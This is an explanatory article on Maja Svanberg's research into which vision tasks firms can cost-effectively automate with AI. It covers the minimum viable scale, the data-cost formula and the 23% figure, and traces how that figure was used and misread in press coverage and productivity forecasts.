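# Maja Svanberg on which tasks are cost-effective to automate with AI

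## The question and Svanberg's 2023 thesis

Maja Svanberg studies artificial intelligence (AI) and the labour market as an affiliate of FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She has a degree in computer science from Wellesley College, and MIT FutureTech's profile *Maja Svanberg* lists earlier jobs in data and engineering at Spotify, Palantir and Einride. Her central claim is that even if a machine can do a task, a firm may not save money by using it. She first developed this argument in a 2023 master's thesis. *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 working paper by Svanberg, Li and colleagues, then applied it to vision tasks, which are pieces of work that computer vision (AI that interprets images) could take over, such as checking products for defects. The paper estimated that, at the costs of the time, automation would be cost-effective for only 23% of the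 wages paid for these tasks.

The practical question is how quickly AI takes over tasks. If it took over half of all tasks within a few years, the labour market would suffer an enormous shock. Spread over decades, the same change might be more like the move from farming to manufacturing, which workers adapted to.

### What an exposure score measures

Most earlier forecasts measured "AI exposure", meaning whether AI could technically do or help with a task, regardless of cost. These forecasts usually draw on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Each description is a line or two long. For example, acute care nurses monitor ventilators and gambling cage workers cash checks. A rater reads the description and judges whether AI could do the work or speed it up. Researchers then add up the judgements by occupation and use employment data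 to estimate how many workers are exposed.

The best-known example is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which studied large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT. Human annotators and GPT-4 labeled tasks separately. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. It counted as exposed through software if the model alone fell short but software built on top of it could cut the time as much without losing quality. About 15% of tasks were directly exposed. Including tasks exposed through software raised the share to 47% on the human labels and 56% on GPT-4's, which is the source of the "about half of tasks" figure.

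So most of that half depends on software that somebody would still have to build, and the scoring doesn't account for what that would cost. An intermediate measure comes closest, by giving a task that needs extra software half the weight of a directly exposed one to reflect the further investment. But the weight is the same whether the software would cost ten thousand dollars or ten million.

This is why the score cannot give an adoption rate. Firms decide whether to adopt a system, and the rubric leaves out their wage bills, their headcounts, the price of the system and any timescale. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict a timeline, warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation, and did not separate tools that help a worker from tools that replace one. They also conceded that their annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations.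 Readers who treat the score as a forecast assume that firms will automate every task they can. Neil Thompson, who supervised Svanberg's thesis and co-wrote the 2024 paper, identified this assumption in an interview, MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024).

Forecasters who need dates have to get them from other sources. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for instance, combined a task-based framework with a separate adoption timeline based on how comparable technologies spread in the past. The gap between scores and outcomes has not closed since. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues survey the literature and contrast the broad exposure in task-based measures with modest aggregate effects and mixed evidence on employment.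 High deployment costs would produce that pattern, but so would slow reorganisation inside firms or data too coarse to reveal an effect. The gap alone therefore does not prove Svanberg right.

### Minimum viable scale

The cost argument is based on how the costs of human labour and AI change with the amount of work. Human labour costs roughly the same per unit of work at any scale, since a firm that needs twice as much inspection needs twice as many inspectors. An AI system has a large cost up front and a small cost for each further use, so its average cost starts far above that of labour and falls as the firm uses it more. The point where the two average-cost curves cross is the minimum viable scale, above which the AI system is cheaper than people.

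A little algebra makes this exact. Let *F* be the fixed cost of the system over its life, *c* its running cost per unit of work, and *w* the labour cost of the same unit. At *n* units the system costs *F*/*n* + *c* on average. Setting this equal to *w* gives the minimum viable scale:

*n*\* = *F* / (*w* − *c*)

When running costs are tiny, this is close to *F*/*w*, and automation is cost-effective if the wages paid for this one task over the system's life exceed the cost of building it.

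Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the point with a small bakery. Five bakers earn $48,000 each, and checking ingredients for spoilage makes up roughly 6% of a baker's duties. A camera that did the checking would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of developing, installing and maintaining it. If the system cost $1 million over five years, leaving aside running costs and interest, each baker's share of the checking would be worth $14,400 over that time. A firm would then need about 70 bakers to break even, which an industrial bakery may have. Both bakeries would use the same technology and have the same exposure score.

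The concept comes from an earlier MIT thesis that Thompson also supervised, Borge's *Deep pockets* (2022). *Deep pockets* showed that the threshold depends on the required performance, because a more accurate system costs more to build and so needs a larger deployment to pay for itself. Borge also concluded that if only large deployments pay, demand will concentrate and new platforms will arise to serve it. Svanberg took up both the cost comparison and the worry about concentration.

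### The thesis

Svanberg (2023), in *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, starts from the premise that deploying a technology is ultimately an economic decision. Her framework keeps the condition that automation be technically feasible and adds that the system must cost less than paying the people who now do the task. She applied it to computer vision in the US economy outside farming, combining earlier research on the cost of vision systems with government data on wages, tasks and firm sizes. Exposure studies leave out firm size, which helps show how much of a given task a single employer buys.

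In an interview with MIT's Technology and Policy Program, which gave the thesis its 2023 prize, Svanberg said that computer vision is cheaper than human labour across the economy, but that within firms this holds only for the very largest. Both statements follow from the minimum viable scale. An industry's total pay for one kind of inspection can far exceed the price of a system, but when that total is divided among thousands of employers, almost every share falls below that price. She found that in smaller companies, the pay attached to a task does not cover the cost of developing a system to do it.

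The industry-wide part of the finding, unlike the single-firm part, assumes that one system could serve many workplaces. Svanberg and colleagues later cautioned that O*NET combines reading X-rays and ultrasound images into one task, although a system that finds broken bones may be no use for finding tumours. Where tasks with the same description differ in this way, the industry total overstates what any one system could replace.

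Svanberg also identified data as the main driver of the systems' development cost. This is because engineers rarely build a system from scratch. They take a model already trained on a large, general collection of images and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on pictures of the particular task. *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (Thompson, Fleming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on cars, which is still useful for snowmobiles because both require it to detect lines and edges. But before a model can recognize hairline cracks in one factory's castings, someone has to photograph and label examples of them.

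The same paper considers a firm that has 51,000 labelled examples and wants to sort images into two classes with 96.5% accuracy. The firm must acquire about 149,000 more examples, which cost $93,423 at 63 cents each, while the computing needed to train the cheapest suitable model costs $9,611. The example leaves out engineers' pay, which can be large. But data is also the cost that grows fastest as the required accuracy rises. The regression that Thompson and colleagues fitted implies that halving a fine-tuned model's error rate takes roughly 280 times as much data.

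### Market power and shared data

Svanberg argued that the cost of data affects market power. Computer vision, like AI in general, offers economies of scale, so the firms that adopt it first and most widely will produce more cheaply. The main expense in adopting it is data about the task. Existing firms can collect this data from their daily operations, while a newcomer has no production line to film. Incumbents therefore start with an advantage that doesn't depend on better engineering, and markets may concentrate around them.

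Concentration can also hurt workers whose jobs are never automated. Drawing on labour-market research, Svanberg warned of a "systemic power shift from workers to firms". When a trade has only a few employers, its workers have fewer other offers to bargain with. In the MIT TPP interview, she added that greater market power is bad for consumers too. If exclusive access to data is the barrier, she suggested, policy-makers can lower it by helping firms in an industry share data, so that new entrants can afford to build competing systems.

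This holds only if data is hard to get any other way. Experts disagree about whether it is, at least for generative AI. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that developers can get training data from thriving markets or open sources, so access is not currently a barrier. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, holds that control over data has become a central source of market power. Neither position applies neatly to the thesis, which concerns images of particular tasks. One of the case studies behind the 2024 paper involved a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. Data markets are unlikely to sell such images. Images of spoiled fruit are easier to get, since anyone can buy fruit, let it rot and photograph it. Her argument is strongest for proprietary objects and closed workplaces, and weak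 for things that an outsider can photograph.

Incumbents may also have less data than the argument suggests. Svanberg and colleagues point out that many vision tasks take place with no camera present. A firm without cameras has the advantage of owning the place where the data could be collected, but it still has to pay to collect it.

A larger difficulty for the thesis is that the advantage may be too small to reshape a market. Svanberg and colleagues later judged that vision tasks are too small a part of most firms' costs for an edge in vision to produce large differences in competitiveness. They estimated that these tasks account for 1.6% of US non-farm compensation, so even a firm that automated all of them at no cost would, on average, cut its labour bill by only 1.6%. That is hardly enough to drive out competitors, except in trades where most of the work is visual.

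The objection is weaker for AI in general, which the thesis also covered, because language tasks account for far more of the wage bill than vision tasks do. But Svanberg and colleagues also observe that language models transfer between contexts much better than vision models, and a newcomer who can use a general model has less need of an incumbent's records. The thesis requires both a large share of costs and a strong dependence on private data. Vision tasks seem to meet only the second condition, while language tasks may meet the first but depend less on private data.

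Shared data alone would not make automation worthwhile for a small firm either, because the firm would still have to pay for engineering. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, tasks accounting for about half of the wages for vision tasks were still not worth automating inside single firms. Sharing would do more for an outside supplier that builds one system and sells its use to many firms, an arrangement called AI-as-a-service. Power could then become concentrated in that supplier instead. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same research team, warns that such platforms may turn into natural monopolies, markets in which costs favour a single provider, and leaves open when data should be shared and when it should be restricted.

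A firm that shares its images gives up the advantage that the thesis attributes to it, so the more accurate Svanberg's diagnosis is, the less we should expect firms to share voluntarily. The recipient may be a greater threat than an ordinary rival. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* argues that data from across markets lets generalist firms challenge specialists in their own markets. Firms also have secrets and customers to protect. *Towards understanding inter-organizational data sharing practices and technical tools needs*, a thesis that draws on interviews with data-driven companies in Sweden, ranks privacy among the most important obstacles to sharing.

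Some firms share data when they have a common interest in doing so. Svanberg and colleagues cite a collaboration on self-driving cars around the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which companies pooled data that a third party could not otherwise have collected. Where firms have no such interest, the law could compel them to share. Oxford Internet Institute's *Unlocking innovation through data access* argues for a law requiring large firms to give competitors selected, anonymised data. The proposal addresses firms whose products improve as more people use them. Anonymising a record can protect a customer, but it does not disguise a proprietary part in a photograph, so lawmakers writing a similar rule for industrial images would also have to decide how to protect trade secrets or what to pay for them.

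## The 2024 model: the cost of a vision system against the cost of workers

Svanberg wrote *Beyond AI Exposure* with Wensu Li, Martin Fleming, Brian Goehring and Neil Thompson, and an early draft was her thesis. For each vision task in each size of US firm, the paper compares how much the firm would spend over five years on a system as accurate as its workers and how much it would spend on the workers. Some of the inputs are official statistics, while others are little better than informed guesses.

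### Which tasks count

One O*NET task often covers several skills, so Svanberg and colleagues split each task by its "direct work activities", a list of 2,087 shorter descriptions in the same database. For example, operating an ultrasound machine and interpreting the images counts as two tasks, and only the interpreting is a vision task. The team picked out 190 activities that computer vision might replace, which left 1,922 combinations of task and activity. They reviewed these by hand and kept 420, of which 414 occur in non-farm businesses.

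Svanberg and her co-authors had looked for a quicker method. An existing dataset scored tasks on whether a machine could do them from images, but it gave high scores to analysing market trends and disposing of biomedical waste.

The team selected tasks by hand. Each task had to be repetitive, which ruled out checking how costumes look under the lights, since a costume attendant does this only once per production. It also had to lack a cheaper technical fix, which ruled out reading gauges that could report their values digitally. Finally, the visual part had to be separable from the rest of the work. A guard who searches a cell sees what is in it anyway, so a camera would save nothing. The team also left out driving and flying, because these need very complex systems besides vision. The model therefore excludes much of the visual work in the economy, and its results apply only to tasks that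 consist mostly of recognising images.

The model then divides each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to O*NET's scores for how important each task is to the job. If a baking assistant had only two tasks, kneading with an importance of 5 and mixing with a 3, the model would assign five eighths of the pay to kneading. These scores don't measure time, and a vital check may take only seconds. Svanberg and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far pay follows time, skill or effort.

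### The price of accuracy

The 2024 paper surveyed people who knew the jobs, recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, whereas earlier exposure studies often asked AI experts about jobs they had never done. Respondents gave the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. The model uses the mean answer for each task, with nine respondents per task on average. For 33 tasks, the team found nobody familiar with the work, so it used the mean of the other tasks, which was 92% accuracy.

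In the same survey, the team asked whether images of the work already existed and whether anyone recorded the outcomes. Where the answer was no, respondents rated the cost of collecting the missing data from "very cheap" to "very expensive". The team converted these ratings to dollars using its own scale, which priced a cheap image at 16 cents and a very expensive one at $15.63. The label was an additional cost, priced on the same scale. Respondents could not reliably say how many categories a system would have to tell apart, so the researchers estimated the number themselves.

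Required accuracy and complexity determine how much data a system needs. The formula comes from Thompson and colleagues, who fitted a regression to 48 published results and eight deployments by IBM's clients. With their coefficients, the number of labelled examples *D* is

log₁₀ *D* = [log₁₀(1 − *a*) + 0.813 − 0.609*R* − 0.622*S*] / (−0.123)

Here *a* is the required accuracy, so 1 − *a* is the error rate. *R* is the task's complexity relative to ImageNet, a standard collection of images in a thousand categories. *S* is 1 if the system must outline objects within an image and 0 if it only has to sort whole images.

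The −0.123 is what makes accuracy expensive. Dividing by it means that the data needed grows as the error rate to the power of −8.1, which is the power law behind the 280-fold increase in data for each halving of the error rate. Suppose a system must sort images into ten equally common categories. By the formula, 92% accuracy takes about 9,000 examples and 96% takes about 2.5 million. If images and labels are both cheap, at 32 cents a pair, the first set costs $2,900 and the second $815,000. The model also assumes yearly retraining on a similar amount of data, which brings the five-year cost to roughly $16,000 and $4.5 million. (The paper does not work this example, but the prices and formulas are its own.)

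An exponent this steep magnifies small mistakes in the survey. If respondents say the highest acceptable error rate is 4% when employers would tolerate 5%, the model overstates the data needed by a factor of six. Respondents could easily be wrong by that much, since Svanberg and colleagues note that most workers have only a vague idea of their acceptable error rate and may count mistakes from other parts of the job.

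The formula is also least reliable for accuracies above 95%, which about 40% of the vision tasks require. None of the results behind it were that accurate, so for those tasks the model extrapolates. Thompson and colleagues tested their regression on six deployments they had held back. Three of these had error rates of 3% or less, and the regression overestimated the error for all three. One system, listed under Boston Scientific, a maker of medical devices, reached a 1% error rate with 61,000 examples. According to the formula, that would take about five billion. The reported error is rounded, but even at 1.5% the formula would require nearly 200 million. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the model greatly overestimates the cost of very accurate systems.

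The paper is not quite consistent about how much this matters. It reports in its robustness section that curves estimated by other researchers do not substantially change the results, but states in its limitations section that the same curves "can have more substantial effects".

### Engineers, computing and the decision rule

The engineering costs come from a single case study of a six-month demand-forecasting project that involved no computer vision. Building the system cost $1,765,000 and maintaining it cost $242,840 a year. Svanberg and colleagues applied these figures to all 414 tasks, reasoning that the costs reflect the complexity of the engineering process rather than of the task.

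Six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each, account for more than four fifths of the building cost. The client's own engineers each cost less than half as much. If the client's engineers had done IBM's share of the work at their own rate, the system would have cost about $925,000 to build. A firm with a capable technical staff might therefore pay much less than the model assumes.

Computing adds little to the cost by comparison. The model uses Amazon's price of 34 cents an hour for a modest graphics processor, or 40 cents after allowing for idle time. At that price, one round of training on 2.5 million images costs about $3. Training cost $9,611 in the worked example by Thompson and colleagues, which used a price per operation about a million times higher. For running the system, the team assumed one hour of processor time for every hour of labour replaced. They deliberately overestimated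 this, since they calculated that the processor could handle almost 14,000 images a second.

All this adds up to the cost of the system over its life:

*C*(machine) = build + data + training + Σ [(maintenance + new data) / 1.05ᵗ + (running + retraining) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ]

The sum runs over five years, from *t* = 0 to 4, because US national accounts write off custom software over about that long. Dividing by 1.05 for each year discounts later spending at 5%, and the 1.22 reflects the falling price of computing. The cost of labour is simpler:

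*C*(human) = Σ (wage × 1.449 × task's share of the job × number of workers) / 1.05ᵗ

The factor 1.449 adds benefits to wages. A vision task is cost-effective to automate if *C*(machine) is less than *C*(human). The headline figure is the labour cost of the cost-effective tasks divided by the labour cost of all vision tasks.

The rule allows only full replacement by a system that matches the worker. Svanberg and colleagues argue that a weaker system could not take over the task, because an employer would dismiss a worker who performed below the surveyed threshold. They also argue that a better system would cost so much more that the matching one would usually become affordable first. This is reasonable for full replacement, but it leaves out firms that buy a cheap, mediocre system and keep a person to handle the hard cases. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues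 (2026) allow that choice and estimate that individual firms would automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks.

### The bakery again

The break-even point of about 70 bakers is based on a system cost of $1 million and leaves out benefits and interest. The break-even point is higher with the paper's own cost figures.

Checking ingredients takes up 6% of a baker's work, which costs a firm $4,174 a year per baker in wages and benefits, or about $19,000 over five years after discounting. Building and maintaining the system costs $2.87 million over the same period. A firm would therefore need about 150 bakers to cover the engineering cost, before buying any data. The paper also includes an estimate for a "bare-bones" team of two part-time engineers, which would cost $165,000 to build the system and $122,840 a year to maintain it. The five-year total is then $723,000,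 and the threshold falls to about 38 bakers.

Government data give the sizes of firms but not how many people each one employs in each occupation, so they don't show how many firms have 150 bakers. Svanberg and colleagues inferred this from an earlier estimate of how many occupations a typical workplace contains. They assumed that a firm with one site has ten occupations of equal size, and that the number of occupations grows with the fourth root of the number of sites. On that assumption, a firm with 150 bakers would have 1,500 employees if it had one site and about 4,700 if it had a hundred.

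Real bakeries employ more bakers than that, and real hospitals employ more nurses. Spreading occupations evenly makes the workforce for a task look smaller than it is in firms that specialise in it, so it probably understates how much automation would be cost-effective.

### What the 23% refers to

According to the model, 36% of jobs in US non-farm businesses include at least one vision task, and 8% include at least one that the employer would save money by automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of compensation in these businesses, and those worth automating account for 0.4%. In both cases, the second figure is about 23% of the first, allowing for rounding.

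Much of the coverage left out that the findings apply only to vision tasks. Davies (2024) reported in the Euronews article *AI is too expensive to replace humans in jobs right now* that AI could cost-effectively replace 23% of workers' wages, which is nearly 60 times the paper's figure. Rai (2024) wrote of "23% of workers, measured in terms of dollar wages" in the Bloomberg story *AI far too expensive to replace humans in most jobs*. Both articles also describe about 1,000 visual tasks, although the paper analysed 414.

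MIT's own publicity made a different mistake, reporting a figure about pay as if it were about jobs. MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*, a press release from the laboratory where Thompson works, says that replacing people makes sense in about a fourth of the jobs where vision is a key component. Stackpole's *Automation may be possible*, an article for MIT's business school, says that the barriers could leave about three quarters of jobs unchanged. It is true that 23% of the jobs that include a vision task include at least one worth automating, but vision tasks make up only 2% to 30% of any occupation, so the rest of the job remains.

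Some of this confusion comes from the paper itself, which in places refers to 23% of vision tasks instead of 23% of the pay for them. Thompson did the same in the interview with MIT IDE. The two percentages would be equal only if the tasks worth automating had average pay, but in the model, tasks with large wage bills are more likely to be worth automating.

The result depends mostly on firm size. The median employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost no vision task is worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The savings are concentrated in retail, health care, and transport and warehousing, which have the most vision work. Retail and transport also include some of the country's largest employers.

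### How far the result moves

To see how much the 23% depends on their assumptions, Svanberg and colleagues changed the costs one at a time. These are the main ranges they tried:

| Assumption | Cheaper case | Base case | Dearer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost | One fifth | $1,765,000, then $242,840 a year | Double |
| Price of data | Half | From the survey | Double |
| Hour of processor time | $0.10 | $0.34 | $1.00 |
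| Life of the system | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| Retraining | Never | Yearly | Every two months |
| Required accuracy, for a task at 92% | 85% | 92% | 96% |

None of these changes raised the share above 33%. Changes to engineering, data and required accuracy had the largest effect. The team also considered that a system might be worth more than the worker it replaces, for instance because it can cover an extra shift. If it were worth twice as much, the share would rise to 30%. By the same logic, the difference between taxes on labour and on software is too small to matter much.

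The result changes so little because the wage bills for single tasks vary enormously from firm to firm. Some are too small to justify a $1,000 system, while others would justify one that cost more than $100 million. Halving the price adds only the tasks that were already close to being worth automating, so the share grows steadily only if the price keeps halving.

Changing one cost at a time can miss cases where several costs are low together, as in a firm with both cheap engineers and cheap data. Only the bare-bones case lowers several at once. It assumes free data, free computing and the two-engineer team, and it raises the share to 49%. That team costs more over five years than the cheaper engineering case in the table, which left the share at 33% or less. The extra automation must therefore come from free data, since computing is already so cheap. This makes the doubts about the data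 formula more serious. If very accurate systems need far less data than the formula implies, the true share at 2024 costs could be well above 23%, though with the same engineering costs it would probably stay below half.

### A check against past unemployment

All of these tests vary the model's own inputs. The paper's one comparison with what happened to workers uses the method of Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*. They collected monthly records from every US state's unemployment office for 2010 to 2020 and calculated the probability that a worker in a given occupation was receiving benefits. They then tested how well existing exposure scores explained differences in that probability. The best single score, by Arntz and colleagues, explained only 10.7% of the variation (an R² of 0.107), while all the scores together explained 29.1%.

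Svanberg and colleagues added two measures of their own: the share of an occupation's work that consists of vision tasks, and how close those tasks are to being cheaper for a machine to do. Together these explained 10.9%. They call this "particularly noteworthy" because their measures cover only computer vision, while most of the others cover more kinds of automation.

That is too generous, because the lead over Arntz and colleagues is 0.2 percentage points and requires two variables, while they use one. The data group workers into broad categories such as healthcare support, and the comparison does not control for schooling, season or region. Frank and colleagues found that a baseline of such factors, along with the skills each occupation requires, explained 57.9% of the variation without any exposure score. An occupation with a lot of visual inspection may have high unemployment for reasons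 unrelated to computer vision. Frank, Ahn and Moro warn in the published version, *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025), that relying on any single score will misrepresent AI's effect on work.

The regression also does not test the paper's main claim, that costs predict automation better than exposure does. To test that, the team would have had to run the regression with exposure alone and then see how much the cost measure added, but the paper reports only a regression with both.

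## The 2024 forecasts and their use in estimates of growth

The 23% estimate is for a single point in time, with each firm building its own systems at early-2020s costs. Svanberg and colleagues forecast how automation would spread by changing one condition at a time. In some simulations, a single system does more work, which spreads its fixed cost over a larger wage bill. In others, systems become cheaper every year.

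### One system for many firms

Firms could gain scale by growing, but the team expects this to have little effect. Even if every firm employed people in a single occupation, the wage bill for each task would be only ten times the figure used in the model.

Automation would be cost-effective for far more work if one system were sold to many firms, as AI-as-a-service. To measure this potential, the team ignored the boundaries between firms and compared the cost of one system with the total that employers in an industry, or in the whole country, pay for the task. If each system served the entire US economy, automation would be cheaper than labour for tasks that account for 88% of the pay for vision tasks. Suppliers could get most of this without a national market, because much of the necessary scale already exists within "industry groups", a classification fine enough to separate bakeries and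 tortilla makers from other food manufacturers.

The 88% is an upper limit, though, because the calculation assumes that every employer signs up and leaves out the cost of winning customers and the supplier's profit.

Svanberg and colleagues doubt that suppliers could come close to it soon. Tasks with the same description can still need different systems, firms may keep their images private, and selling is slow. The paper cites a sales blogger's figure that companies selling IT to large firms close as few as 20% of their deals, along with older research on how organisations and their workers resist change. The bare-bones case also supports this doubt, because the half of vision-task pay that even those cheap systems could not profitably replace is spread in small amounts across many potential customers, and a supplier would have to win over each of them.

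To estimate when this would happen, the team assumed that a firm can apply its system to more work each year by selling it to others. If its market starts at size *X* and grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches *Xg* after one year and *Xg*² after two. The firm builds the system as soon as the market is large enough to justify the cost. Large firms have to sell to smaller ones before selling to their biggest rivals, an order the team named after antitrust law.

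With growth of 20% a year, the market expands about sixfold in a decade, and significant automation happens within that time. At 5%, the market takes 14 years to double, and automation takes decades to reach its full potential. At 10%, the market doubles every seven years, and the pace of automation falls in between. The team chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from the growth of real platforms. It also applied the same rate to every task, although a tool for classifying diamonds (one of the paper's real examples) is probably easier to sell than one for spotting spoiled ingredients.

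### Falling costs

Because of these obstacles, Svanberg and colleagues expect much of the spread of automation to come from cheaper systems. If the total cost of a system fell by 50% a year from 2022, tasks accounting for half of the pay for vision work would be worth automating by 2026. At 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Even in the faster case, the share would only about double by 2026, while the cost of a system would fall to a sixteenth of its 2022 level.

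The reason is that wage bills for single tasks differ so widely that each halving of costs reaches only the next band of firms. The team's test of a system's value shows how wide a band is. Doubling the value, which has the same effect on the decision as halving the cost, raised the share from 23% to 30%. Each halving therefore adds about seven percentage points. If costs fall at a yearly rate *d*, the share after *t* years, in per cent, is

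share ≈ 23 + 7 × *t* × log₂[1 / (1 − *d*)]

This rule of thumb is not in the paper, but it reproduces the paper's forecasts. If costs fall by 50% a year, they halve every year, and the share reaches 51% by 2026. If they fall by 10% a year, they take about six and a half years to halve, and the share reaches 44% in 2042.

The rule breaks down when few tasks remain to be automated. Even if costs fell by 50% a year, people would still do some vision tasks more cheaply in 2042. This is odd, because twenty halvings would cut the cost of a $3 million system to about $3. The likely explanation is that the model's estimated data costs run to billions of dollars for the most demanding tasks, where its data formula is least reliable.

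These curves all describe the cost of the whole system. Cheaper computing alone would barely lower that cost, because nearly all of the money is spent on engineers and data. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the component that improves most slowly will determine how fast the total cost falls. They think better developer tools, more digital records and better foundation models (broadly trained models that can be adapted to many tasks) might lower the other costs, though less predictably. They do not say which curve is most likely.

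### The comparison with ordinary job losses

The team converted the curves into yearly losses, assuming that firms automate a task the year it becomes worthwhile. If costs fall 50% a year, the losses peak at 6–8% of the pay for vision tasks. For comparison, US private employers eliminated 11% of their jobs each year from 2017 to 2019 but created enough new ones for a net gain of 1.6%. If platforms grow, the losses would exceed 11% only briefly, if at all. Svanberg and colleagues conclude that job displacement from AI will be substantial but gradual, which leaves time for policy and retraining.

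For computer vision alone, this conclusion is if anything too cautious. Vision tasks are such a small part of the wage bill that automation would remove only about 0.1% of US non-farm businesses' labour spending in a peak year. Few firms would also automate as fast as the simulation assumes.

But the comparison leaves out the 23% that was already worth automating, because the 6–8% counts only tasks that become worth automating during the year. The paper says this 23% should cause a significant initial shock, but gives no yearly figure. If firms automated those tasks over three years, that would add nearly 8 percentage points a year. In a peak year, the total would be about 15% of the pay for vision tasks, well above the 11% benchmark. If firms took ten years, it would add only about 2 points a year.

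The two percentages also describe different kinds of loss. Cooks whose restaurant closes can look for work at another one, but machines become cheaper than workers at a task for many employers at about the same time, so people who specialised in it may have to change occupation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, model this difficulty by assuming that unemployed workers search less effectively outside their own occupation. In their "modest" scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In their "extreme" one, nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed by then. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios, but their model shows why an economy that copes with 11% turnover may not cope with the same amount of automation. The problem is milder for vision,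 since vision tasks make up at most 30% of any occupation.

Other kinds of AI would spread alongside computer vision. Svanberg and colleagues expect computer vision to partly replace older forms of automation, so the job losses would not simply add up. However, their conclusion about AI as a whole holds only if other kinds of AI are also expensive to customise. They argue that many language systems will still need fine-tuning, for instance on a firm's own products, but they leave to future work the question of how many language tasks need none.

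### From 23% to a growth forecast

Economists who forecast growth need to know what share of exposed tasks firms will actually automate, and several of them took the 23%. The best-known case is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2024) estimated how much AI would add to US total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. He used Hulten's theorem, by which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. Written out in full, the calculation is

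TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour savings × labour's share of costs

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

The 20% of tasks exposed to AI comes from the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, weighted by wages. Multiplying it by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy. The 27% saving in labour costs averages two experiments, in which people wrote 40% faster with ChatGPT and customer service staff worked 14% faster with an AI assistant. Since labour accounts for just over half of costs in the affected industries, the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying this by the 4.6% makes TFP 0.66% higher after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers the ten-year figure to 0.53% because he assumes AI will save less on tasks without a clear measure of success.

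He concedes in a footnote that extending a vision result to all AI is "not an innocuous step", and says he had no comparable estimate for other kinds. The 23% is also a poor match for the other inputs. Svanberg and colleagues asked when a firm should pay for a custom system that takes over a task completely. The people in the two experiments kept their tasks and did them faster with a tool, in one case ChatGPT, which a firm can start using without building anything. Svanberg's test starts from $1.8 million of engineering, so it gives little indication of how many firms would pay for such a tool.

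Acemoglu also changes the date of the 23%, describing it as the share of vision tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years. In the 2024 paper it is the share already worth automating at current costs, and it rises in every simulation. He knew of the simulations but left them out of his main estimate, because cheaper processors do not make programmers or data cheaper. That is a good reason to distrust the simulation in which costs fall 50% a year, but not to assume that costs won't fall at all. As a check, he tried a fall of 10% a year, which raised the profitable share to 30% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%. He called this rate "quite aggressive", although it is the slowest of the three in the 2024 paper.

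A better argument for a low number is that firms often fail to make changes that would be profitable. Acemoglu notes that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019 and that reorganising a firm around a new technology is slow and expensive. Partly for these reasons, he considers 0.66% an upper bound. The 23% figure may be a reasonable guess at how much firms will have automated by the mid-2030s, but the 2024 paper offers no evidence for it as an estimate of adoption.

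Later forecasts applied the 23% figure to different dates. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Productivity in Europe*, estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 1% over five years. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists their inputs, which include an adoption rate of 23%. Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that firms will "eventually" automate 23% of exposed tasks and then applies its adoption timeline, though it lets the profitable share grow over the following two decades. The 23% figure has therefore been used as the share worth automating today, in five years, in ten years and in the long run.

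The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a TFP gain of 1.5% by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's estimate. One reason is that it puts the exposed share at 40%, while Acemoglu got 20% from the same scores. He counted only tasks that AI could do at least 90% of, and the model also counts those it could do between 50% and 90% of.

Acemoglu's formula is a simple product, so the effect of the 23% is easy to calculate. If every exposed task were worth automating, his other inputs would still give a TFP gain of only 2.9% over ten years. Svanberg's argument about costs explains a good part of his low forecast, but far from all of it. Goldman Sachs expects AI to automate 25% of all work tasks eventually and to raise US labour productivity by 15%. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* reports that the bank's economists attribute the difference in the share of tasks automated largely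 to Acemoglu's 20% and 23% together.

### Different inputs, different answers

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used different numbers in the same formula and got a result ten times as large. They object to the 23% figure because using it means holding the profitable share constant for a decade, and because it covers only computer vision, where they think progress has been less spectacular than in handwriting or speech recognition. They estimate from the cost curves in Svanberg's 2024 paper that the share would reach about 50% within ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if costs halved every year. They use 50% in their main estimate.

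This corrects the date but introduces another error. The 22% is the yearly fall in the price of computing, but the curve they used describes the cost of the whole system. Computing is a small part of that cost, so a 22% fall in its price would leave the share close to 23%. The share would reach 50% only if engineering and data became cheaper just as quickly, or if AI needed much less of both.

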